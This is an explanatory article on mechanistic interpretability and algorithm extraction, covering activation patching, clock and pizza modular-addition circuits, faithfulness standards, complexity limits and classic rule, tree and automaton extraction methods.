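# Can neural networks be trained to write down the algorithms their own weights implement?

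## What it means for a network to state its own algorithm

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers, called weights. It repeats a few simple instructions: multiply the input by a table of numbers, add, apply a simple nonlinear function, and pass the result on. The network's abilities depend on its weights, which a training procedure adjusts in small steps until the outputs fit many examples. Nobody writes down the method the finished network will use, so developers can have a network that adds, translates or writes software without any description of how it does so apart from the weights.

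Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the algorithm a network implements by studying its internal computations. A narrower aim is to have a model write the description as code, equations or exact rules that someone could run and check. The network under study is the target network, and the model that writes the description is the explainer, which may be the target, a copy of it or another model. Extraction means turning a trained network into an explicit program. In self-extraction, the target or its copy writes that program. A modern language model can write a fluent description of almost anything, so most of the difficulty is in determining whether the description is true, and "true" can mean several things.

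### The parts of a network

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from those weights and a particular input, so they vary with the input. A claim about the network's algorithm concerns which quantities appear among the activations and how the weights turn one quantity into the next.

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a lookup table, the embedding, to turn each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: each head computes how much one position should draw on each of the others and adds the resulting mixture.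 Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (these entries are the neurons), and shrinks the result back. With a normalisation step left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

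After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each possible next token. Each head and MLP only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the embedding plus all their contributions. A researcher can therefore remove or swap one contribution and see how the later computation changes. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour.

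Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. This changes the weights, so a network fine-tuned to describe itself is no longer exactly the network it describes.

### Testing a claim about a mechanism

An activation can correlate with a quantity that the network never uses, so observation alone cannot establish a mechanism. Researchers therefore use interventions such as ablation, in which they replace a component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and record how the answer changes. Ablation is imprecise because one activation carries many facts at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that the sentence concerns a location and that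 the landmark is the Colosseum, and an ablation may damage any of this information.

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in only one fact. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with the saved value from the same layer and position. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the information is located.

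What a patch tests depends on its direction. Suppose a network shows the behaviour of interest on one prompt (the clean prompt) but not on an altered version (the corrupted prompt). Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the originals were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that these tests can disagree. If component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either one is enough for C, restoring A alone restores the output, but corrupting A alone does nothing. Real networks contain this second kind of redundancy, with backup heads that become active when a researcher disables the main one. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated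 for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

Patching results also apply only to the prompts tried and the difference between them. Even a mechanism that has passed its tests is usually incomplete. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

### One sum, worked by two procedures

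Addition modulo a prime is a small enough example to follow from start to finish. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to $p-1$, and must return the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. A clock works the same way with 12 in place of the prime, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with $p = 113$ and worked out its method from the weights by hand. The transformer had a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, with a little over 220,000 weights in total.

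In their account, the network places numbers on circles and adds angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later named this method the clock, in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Each circle has a whole-number frequency $k$. On that circle, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the embedding supplies the cosine and sine of that angle. This network relied on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

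Take 100 + 50. The sum is 150 and the remainder is 37. At frequency 14, with full turns removed, 100 sits at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. The cosine and sine are −0.7680 and 0.6404 for the first, 0.3406 and 0.9402 for the second. The attention and MLP layers combine them by the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(w_{14}(a+b)) = (-0.7680)(0.3406) - (0.6404)(0.9402) = -0.8637$$
$$\sin(w_{14}(a+b)) = (0.6404)(0.3406) + (-0.7680)(0.9402) = -0.5040$$

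Those are the coordinates of the angle 210.3°, the position of 37 on the same circle. The network then scores every candidate answer $c$ as $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at $c = 37$.

In practice, one circle doesn't separate the candidates clearly enough. At frequency 14, the number 45 lies only 3.2° from 37 and scores 0.998, nearly a tie. The output matrix adds the scores from all five frequencies, and a wrong candidate that scores high at one frequency scores lower at others. The calculation below gives each frequency equal weight, although the trained network has its own coefficients.

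| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues checked the account by ablation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores significantly raised the loss, the measure of error used in training. Deleting nearly everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. They also found ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and removing these made the network do worse than uniform guessing.

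Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks with $p = 59$ and reported a different procedure in a variant with constant attention. The pizza method, as they call it, takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle and works out which "slice" of the disc it falls in. The score for a candidate becomes

$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)| \cdot \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. With $p = 113$ and frequency 14, that factor is 0.819 for 100 + 50. For 77 + 73, which also makes 150, the two points lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint falls almost on the centre of the circle, and the factor drops to 0.014. The clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. A pizza network has to rely on its other circles for such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues restricted theirs to a single circle, accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent,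 and three circles brought it back to 91.4. Their clock network scored 100 per cent with three.

The one-line program `return (a + b) % 113` gives the same output as any network that has fully learned the task, clock or pizza, on all 12,769 possible inputs. But it contains no circles or frequencies, and no other information about how the network computes that output. Someone who had only this program could not predict that deleting frequency 14 would damage the network, or that 77 + 73 is harder than 100 + 50 for one design but not the other.

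Researchers now dispute whether clock and pizza are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of one abstract procedure, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of nearby candidates and the sets overlap at the correct one. They compare the two to implementations of a standard search algorithm, one built with a linked list and the other with a queue. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied 703 trained networks and found that the designs associated with clocks and with pizzas form nearly the same internal geometry, the pizza's disc. They also found the disc in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and they conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur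 naturally in practice". *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites the pair as evidence that one task admits several algorithms.

All sides agree that these networks put numbers on circles and combine several frequencies. They disagree about the step in between, and about how much detail two procedures must share to count as the same one. Whether a network has one true algorithm at all is a theoretical question. However these questions are resolved, another pair of networks also shows that the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds cyclic quantities such as hours by first computing an ordinary base-10 sum and then mapping it onto the cycle. For ten o'clock plus three hours, it would compute 13 and then 1, whereas the small networks go round the circle in a single step.

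### Three standards for a written program

Behavioural equivalence, the weakest standard, requires the program to give the same outputs as the network on a stated set of inputs, which can be tested by running both. The set can include every input for modular addition but only a sample for a language model, so any claim that the program and the language model agree on other inputs is an extrapolation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that people who treat this kind of agreement as evidence about reasoning rely on the often unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The arithmetic networks are a counterexample because they make the same predictions using different algorithms.

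Mechanistic equivalence also requires the program's intermediate steps to correspond to steps inside the network, which is tested by intervening on the network. The tester needs access to the activations and a hypothesis about which activations stand for which variable in the program. In an interchange intervention, the tester patches those activations from one run into another, makes the matching substitution in the program, and compares the two results. A related method, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks that the network's behaviour stays the same. The two sums above, 100 + 50 and 77 + 73, would make a good test. On the clock account, they are indistinguishable once the angles have been added, so exchanging the activations after that point should not change the scores. On the pizza account, the exchange would cut frequency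 14's contribution to the first sum from 0.819 to 0.014. This test cannot be applied to the one-line program, because it has no intermediate variables to match to activations.

The third standard is that the mechanism itself must have caused the statement. A description can be mechanistically correct by luck, or because the explainer has read about the algorithm. A language model whose training data include the work of Nanda and colleagues could recite the clock method for any modular addition network, including one that uses a different algorithm. To rule this out, a tester has to change the mechanism while holding fixed everything else the explainer might rely on, such as the task, the outputs and the wording of the question, and then check whether the statement changes to match.

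A related test is whether a model can describe itself better than an equally trained outsider with the same information can. This advantage is called privileged access. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) state the hypothesis as this comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, and Barez and colleagues collect mixed evidence on it. Models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have injected into their activations. But in another experiment, models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models.

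All this testing tries to measure what is usually called faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

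Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree, because any explanation simplifies and so must fail somewhere. The modular addition network supports their view. Nanda and colleagues closely fit a simple trigonometric formula to 433 of its 512 neurons, but not to the other 79. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

### Four arrangements

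Researchers have tried to get such statements in four ways. No one of them settles whether a network can state its own algorithm.

An outside procedure can extract a network's algorithm, as when Nanda and colleagues analysed their network by hand. The approach extends to ordinary language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a helix, a line wound around several circles, to the way GPT-J represents numbers. They then replaced the real activation with the fitted helix. On addition problems this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, against 8.34 for the real activation, so the formula preserved most of what the model was using. Such a result shows that a compact description exists, but not whether the network could produce it, since the network supplied only its weights and activations.

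A second model can learn to extract a network's algorithm. It needs many examples of a network, or a part of one, each labeled with a correct statement of its algorithm. Li and colleagues generate their labels with existing interpretability methods, including activation patching, and train several models as explainers of Llama-3.1-8B. The quality of the labels limits this approach, because an explainer that fits them perfectly also reproduces their mistakes.

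The model can also answer questions about itself, either as it stands or after fine-tuning. The third standard matters most here, and so does ground truth, an independent account of the mechanism to check the answer against. Without one, we can judge only whether a self-description is plausible. Li and colleagues test this arrangement in the same experiments by fine-tuning a copy of the target as one of the explainers. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the copy while the target stays fixed.

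Finally, a model can take a network's weights as input and write out the network's program as code, which is called decompilation. Training or testing such a model requires networks whose programs are already known, such as those compiled from RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The weights determine how the network responds to every input, so in principle they give the model all the information it needs. The difficulty is the number of weights, which is over 220,000 for a network that can only add and about eight billion for Llama-3.1-8B.

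## What theory says about whether a short, true program exists

There may be no description of a network's computation shorter than its weights. Even if a short program exists, finding it may take too long, several programs may fit equally well, and the network may be unable to write any of them down. Theorists have results on all of these points, and some are discouraging.

### Most functions have no short program

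Consider the functions that take 10 bits (zeros or ones) and return one bit. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs, and a function can answer 0 or 1 on each, so there are $2^{1024}$ such functions. Programs are strings of bits too, and the number of strings with at most 200 bits is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{200} = 2^{201} - 1.$$

Each program computes at most one function, so these programs cover fewer than one in $2^{823}$ of the functions, or about one in $10^{248}$. Allowing longer programs still covers only a tiny fraction of the functions until the programs are nearly as long as the full table of answers, which takes 1,024 bits. Fewer than one function in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than its table. Using a different programming language would change these lengths by at most the size of a translator between the two languages.

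Networks can compute every function on 10 bits. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into an equivalent network of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs of 0 and 1, $\mathrm{relu}(1-x)$ is a NOT gate and $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+\dots+x_n-(n-1))$ is an AND gate. So for almost every function on 10 bits, some network computes it but no 200-bit program does, which means no procedure can return a short, exact program for every network.

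But training doesn't pick functions at random. Nanda and colleagues trained a network with more than 220,000 weights to add two numbers modulo 113. The full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits, but the line `return (a + b) % 113` has 20 characters, or 160 bits at eight bits each. The network's behaviour is compressible because the task follows a short rule. Good performance on new inputs is also evidence of compressibility. In a random table, the entries seen in training carry no information about the others, so a network that gets the others right must be using some regularity.

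Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for short programs inside small transformers trained on formal tasks. Their exact translation of a transformer into code is exponentially long, so they have to simplify it to get a short program. They often recovered short programs from models that kept working on inputs longer than those in training, but not from models that failed on longer inputs. This pattern is what one would expect if generalisation and compressibility go together, though a failed search doesn't prove that no short program exists.

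A language model probably contains both compressible and incompressible material. A procedure for adding hours may fit in a few lines of code. But a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" must store that fact, and so must any program with the same behaviour. Since most such facts don't follow from one another, a program for the whole model would consist largely of data.

The program's minimum length also depends on the standard of equivalence. A mechanistically equivalent program must also be behaviourally equivalent, so it can never be shorter than the shortest behaviourally equivalent one. For the modular addition network, a mechanistically equivalent program would have to include the five frequencies and their coefficients. An exact version would also have to account for the 79 neurons that the trigonometric formula didn't fit closely.

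### Finding and checking the program

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. Problems in P have algorithms whose running time grows polynomially. For a problem in NP, anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but finding one may take much longer. For a problem in coNP, anyone can check a proposed counterexample in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, which most theorists believe is impossible. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

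*On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) addressed this question for rule extraction. The gate construction above shows why extracting the smallest set of rules is hard, since it can turn any formula into a network that computes it. If no assignment makes the formula true, the smallest exact description of the network is "always answer 0". A fast procedure for minimal extraction would return that description for exactly those formulas, and so would solve satisfiability.

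Checking a description is hard for the same reason. A single counterexample would refute the claim that a network with 100 input bits always answers 0, but confirming the claim means showing that none of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible inputs gives a different answer. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) considers rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". For ReLU networks, deciding whether a set of rules is consistent, or whether it covers every input, is at least as hard as checking that a single rule holds. All of these problems are coNP-hard once the conditions can combine linear inequalities. If a network wrote out its own rules, people would therefore not have to search for them, but would still have to verify them.

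Even questions about a single input can be hard. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper, and an author who asks what minimum change would have got it accepted, or which of its features were enough to cause the rejection. They compare decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; perceptrons, which are networks with no hidden layers; and multilayer networks. Their results include two harder classes: $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems, for which even checking a proposed solution is a coNP-type problem, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions.

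| Question about a yes/no classifier | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* input bits flip the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most *k* input bits that fixes the answer? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Do these particular bits fix the answer? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With some bits fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

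If a fast procedure could convert any multilayer network into an equivalent decision diagram, one could answer the question in the table's first row quickly by converting the network and reading the answer off the diagram, so P would equal NP. Some questions are hard to answer even about a readable program. For example, finding the smallest sufficient set of bits is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree.

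The search for circuits has similar limits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output without the rest. Deciding whether there is a sufficient circuit with at most a given number of neurons is NP-complete for a single input and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow. The paper also rules out five kinds of approximation, including algorithms that guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

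It is easy to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which meets a weaker standard. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, but it may also contain any number of useless neurons. One can find it by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one deleted. Adolfi and colleagues observe that a well-known automated method for circuit discovery works in much this way, removing components whose loss has little effect. They think this explains why published circuits often contain superfluous parts and stop matching the network outside the data used to find them.

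These are worst-case results. They show that no fast algorithm handles every network (if P and NP differ), but one might still handle most of the networks that training produces. Satisfiability solvers work reasonably well on many practical problems, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input version of circuit discovery into a satisfiability problem, though not the version that covers all inputs. They also allow that trained networks might have some helpful internal structure, but think the evidence so far is against it.

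Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity stays small. For example, a tester can find out whether any combination of 20 suspected backup components matters on a given input by trying all of the roughly one million subsets. The hardness results also assume that the searcher has only the network. Someone who compiled the network from a program already knows the answer, and someone who trained it has the training data and the intermediate versions of the network.

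### Several programs can fit one network

The clock and pizza dispute concerned networks with different internals, but even a single network, with all its weights known, may support several accounts of its algorithm, which is a harder problem for judging self-descriptions. For example, "exactly one of *a* and *b* is true" can be computed as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The two programs give the same answers through different intermediate variables, and interventions don't always settle which variables the network uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) starts from a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that one circuit can support several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This problem is called non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence doesn't determine which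 candidate is right.

How serious this is depends on what counts as a match between a program and a network. The usual formal answer is causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. It treats the program as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. Single neurons rarely correspond to single variables, so researchers first apply an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a new list of numbers with a separate block for each variable. To give variable $v$ the value it has on another input, they run the network on that input, take the activations $h_s$, and compute

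$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big([\phi(h_s)]_v,\ [\phi(h)]_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

The network then continues from $h'$. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer. Researchers usually train $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy and take a high value as evidence that the network implements the program.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the evidence is worthless if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, because every algorithm for a task then matches every network, provided five conditions hold. The network must solve the task, and the set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every possible output. The network also needs enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

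An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. If no two inputs produce the same activations, $\phi$ can pair each activation vector with the values the algorithm's variables would take on that input. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can return whichever activations lead to the algorithm's answer. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond giving each input different activations.

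Sutter and colleagues also show that such maps can be learned in practice. They used a standard test in which a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. Their candidate algorithm had one inner variable, recording the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, it reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained Pythia language models with random weights. It also aligned with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, although neither can do the task. In a separate experiment with small networks that compare pairs of vectors, the relevant variables seemed harder to find in the third layer with linear maps, but this pattern disappeared with non-linear maps.

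An obvious reply is to restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, which can rotate the activation space but not bend it. This assumes that networks store variables along straight directions or in flat subspaces. The modular addition network fits, since each of its circles lies in a plane that a linear map can isolate. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, and a linear search would miss them.

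The experiments give some support to the restriction. During training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most flexible map scored near 100 per cent from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't use it to justify the restriction formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. Another safeguard is to test a map on material unlike its training data. The non-linear map did badly on test sentences with names that had not occurred in training. Such a test seems a sensible minimum requirement, because we can learn nothing about the network from a map that has memorised its examples.

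Sun and Toneva respond to non-identifiability differently, by accepting that one network can have many interpretations and asking when two interpretations are equivalent. They define two interpretations as equivalent if both describe exactly the same networks. This lets them compare two networks' algorithms without writing either one down. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The score approaches 1 if the two networks share an interpretation, because the variant and the other network are then equally likely to be closer, and it is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

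They tested the score on six hand-written programs that decide whether a list of 10 numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the list and two use counting. They built 100 transformers with various architectures from each program. Networks built from the same program scored high against one another. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the recipient-naming task, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies had also found different mechanisms in the two families. The Pythia and GPT-2 result is weaker evidence, because models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ.

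The equivalence approach still requires restricting alignment maps. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that an uninformative interpretation fits any circuit if every map is allowed. But their work suggests a fairer way to mark a self-description. If a model's program differs from the reference program, the tester should check whether the same networks would implement both before counting the difference as an error.

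### Can a system describe itself?

It may seem that a system can't contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a result from the 1930s, shows that programs can avoid this regress. For every computable procedure $F$ that turns programs into programs, there is a program $e$ that behaves exactly as $F(e)$ does. One consequence is that a programmer can write code that obtains its own source and then does anything computable with it. This line of Python prints itself:

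`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The string `s` is a template with a gap marked `%r`. The final instruction fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, and the result is the whole line. The program uses the same text once as data and once as instructions, so no copy has to contain another copy.

The theorem guarantees that some program with the desired behaviour has access to its own source, but not that an existing program, such as a trained network, does. A transformer's weights mostly multiply activations. Later layers receive the products, and no general operation copies a chosen weight into the residual stream, although the rows of the embedding matrix do enter it directly. A network can therefore report its algorithm only if its activations carry information about that algorithm and something connects this information to the words it produces. Ordinary training gives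 little reason to expect either. For example, the loss on modular addition depends on the sums the network predicts, so also representing the fact that it uses frequency 14 would not lower the loss.

A useful statement can be far smaller than the weights. The five frequencies of the addition network fit on one line, and a larger network could easily store them. A language model with the right tools could also open the file that holds its own weights and try to decompile them. Any other model with the same file could try this too, so it would not be privileged access.

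Researchers could instead train a model to give the description, but training changes the weights. Suppose they measure the mechanism of the original weights, $\theta_0$, write a correct description and train the network to produce it, which yields new weights $\theta_1$. If the extra training moved the addition network from frequency 14 to another frequency, the network would still output the old list, which would now be wrong. The researchers could measure $\theta_1$ and train again, but that would produce $\theta_2$. They need weights whose output correctly describes those same weights. Kleene's theorem shows that such fixed points exist for programs in general, but nothing guarantees that repeated training will reach one.

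The usual remedy is to freeze the target and train a copy, as Li and colleagues do. The target keeps the weights $\theta_0$, so the labels stay correct and testers can still intervene on the network that the statements are about. A variant is to train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and treat the network with the adapter switched off as the target.

Freezing the target has a drawback under the third standard, which requires the mechanism itself to have caused the statement. Once the copy exists, changing the target's mechanism can't affect the copy, which would keep giving the same description. To test whether the statement changes with the mechanism, a tester has to alter the network before copying it or include the target's activations in the copy's input.

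## Extracting rules, automata and equations from small networks

Researchers have extracted rules from trained networks since the late 1980s. Most of the networks were small, and a separate procedure always extracted the rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, sorted the methods by how much of the network's internal structure they use. Decompositional methods write a rule for each hidden and output unit. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn a description from its outputs on chosen inputs. Eclectic methods combine the two.

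A description learned only from a network's outputs can at best establish behavioural equivalence, while rules for individual units are at least a hypothesis about its mechanism. Researchers in this area grade rules by their accuracy on the task and by their fidelity, or how often they agree with the network's outputs. Fidelity therefore measures behavioural equivalence, not faithfulness, despite the similar name.

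### Rules from the weights

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a system that converted published rules about DNA into networks whose units mostly stood for the rules' conditions and conclusions. The system added weak links so that training could bring in other evidence, then trained the networks on examples. One network was trained to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene, from 57 letters of DNA. The original rules recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. The trained network did much better, but it had about 3,000 links, and Towell and Shavlik wanted to extract the corrected rules from it.

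They assumed that every unit is either on (near 1) or off (near 0). A unit then switches on when the weights of its active incoming links add up to more than a threshold, called the bias, so each set of links that is sure to exceed the bias gives a rule. The number of possible sets doubles with every added link, and even a capped search returned about 300 rules per problem. Many of these were variations on one pattern, which a single rule could express: "if at least M of these N conditions hold". The M-of-N method looks for such rules directly:

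1. Group each unit's incoming links by similar weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete groups that cannot change whether the unit switches on, or that never do so on the training examples.
4. Retrain the biases with the weights frozen, to repair the damage.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions.
6. Where possible, rewrite it without the weights.

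In their worked example, a unit has three links with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average of 1.1. If the bias is 11, one strong link plus all four weak ones gives 10.5, which is too little, while two strong links alone give 12.2, which is enough. The weak links therefore never matter, and the rule is that at least 2 of the 3 strong links must be active.

On the training examples, the extracted rules agreed with the promoter network 99 per cent of the time. They agreed 93 per cent of the time with a second network, which located the boundaries of the DNA segments that cells cut out before making a protein. When the networks were wrong, the rules agreed with them only 10 and 31 per cent of the time, respectively. Networks usually make few errors on their training data, so these two figures probably rest on few cases, but they suggest that the rules would be a poor guide to how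 the networks fail.

The rules describe a mechanism because they have a variable for each hidden unit. But Towell and Shavlik tested them only by comparing outputs, and after the averaging and retraining, the rules exactly describe a modified network rather than the original. Labeling the variables also requires assuming that training did not change what each unit stood for.

### Trees and programs from queries

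*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree, which is a flow chart of tests that ends in a classification. TREPAN uses the network only to classify inputs and doesn't use its weights.

TREPAN begins by replacing the correct labels on the training examples with the network's own answers. It then repeatedly picks a leaf of the tree to split, choosing the one with the highest value of

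$$\mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at leaf $n$ and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. A leaf that receives 40 per cent of inputs with 90 per cent agreement scores 0.04. One that receives 10 per cent with 50 per cent agreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN would split it first.

To choose the test for that leaf, TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy every earlier test on the path, gets the network's answer for each, and searches for the M-of-N condition that best separates the inputs by answer. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has few examples left at the lower branches, but TREPAN can generate more. In these experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples for every test. It stops splitting a leaf once the network almost certainly gives one answer there, and it stops growing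 the tree at a size limit, which was 15 tests in these experiments.

On four datasets (congressional votes, heart disease and two DNA problems), TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 86 to 96 per cent of test examples. They were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, but less accurate than the networks. On one DNA problem, TREPAN's trees used 10 tests on average, compared with 155 for trees from a standard algorithm.

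Craven and Shavlik note that TREPAN would work equally well on other opaque classifiers, such as one that copies the label of the most similar known example. That generality is useful, but it also means a TREPAN tree is evidence only about the network's behaviour. Because TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, it may also query the network on combinations of values that never occur in real data.

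*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) later applied the same idea to networks that choose actions. Its method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate a network that plays a game or controls a machine. A tree trained only on the network's own games would soon make a mistake and reach positions it had never seen. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records which action the network would have taken in each position, and retrains the tree on the enlarged dataset. It gives extra weight to positions where a wrong action would do more harm. The resulting trees are simple enough to verify automatically. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart.

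Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, extracted short programs instead of trees. They trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched a small, purpose-built language for a program whose actions stayed close to the network's. The programs did better than the network on tracks not used in training, so they must have behaved differently from it there.

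The aim of both projects was to replace the network with something safer or clearer. The proofs about Pong and the pole apply to the trees and do not guarantee anything about the original networks.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but its state comes from a fixed list, and a table gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. The automaton accepts a sequence if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Early extraction methods divided the space of state vectors into cells, treated each cell as one state of an automaton, and recorded how the network moved between cells.

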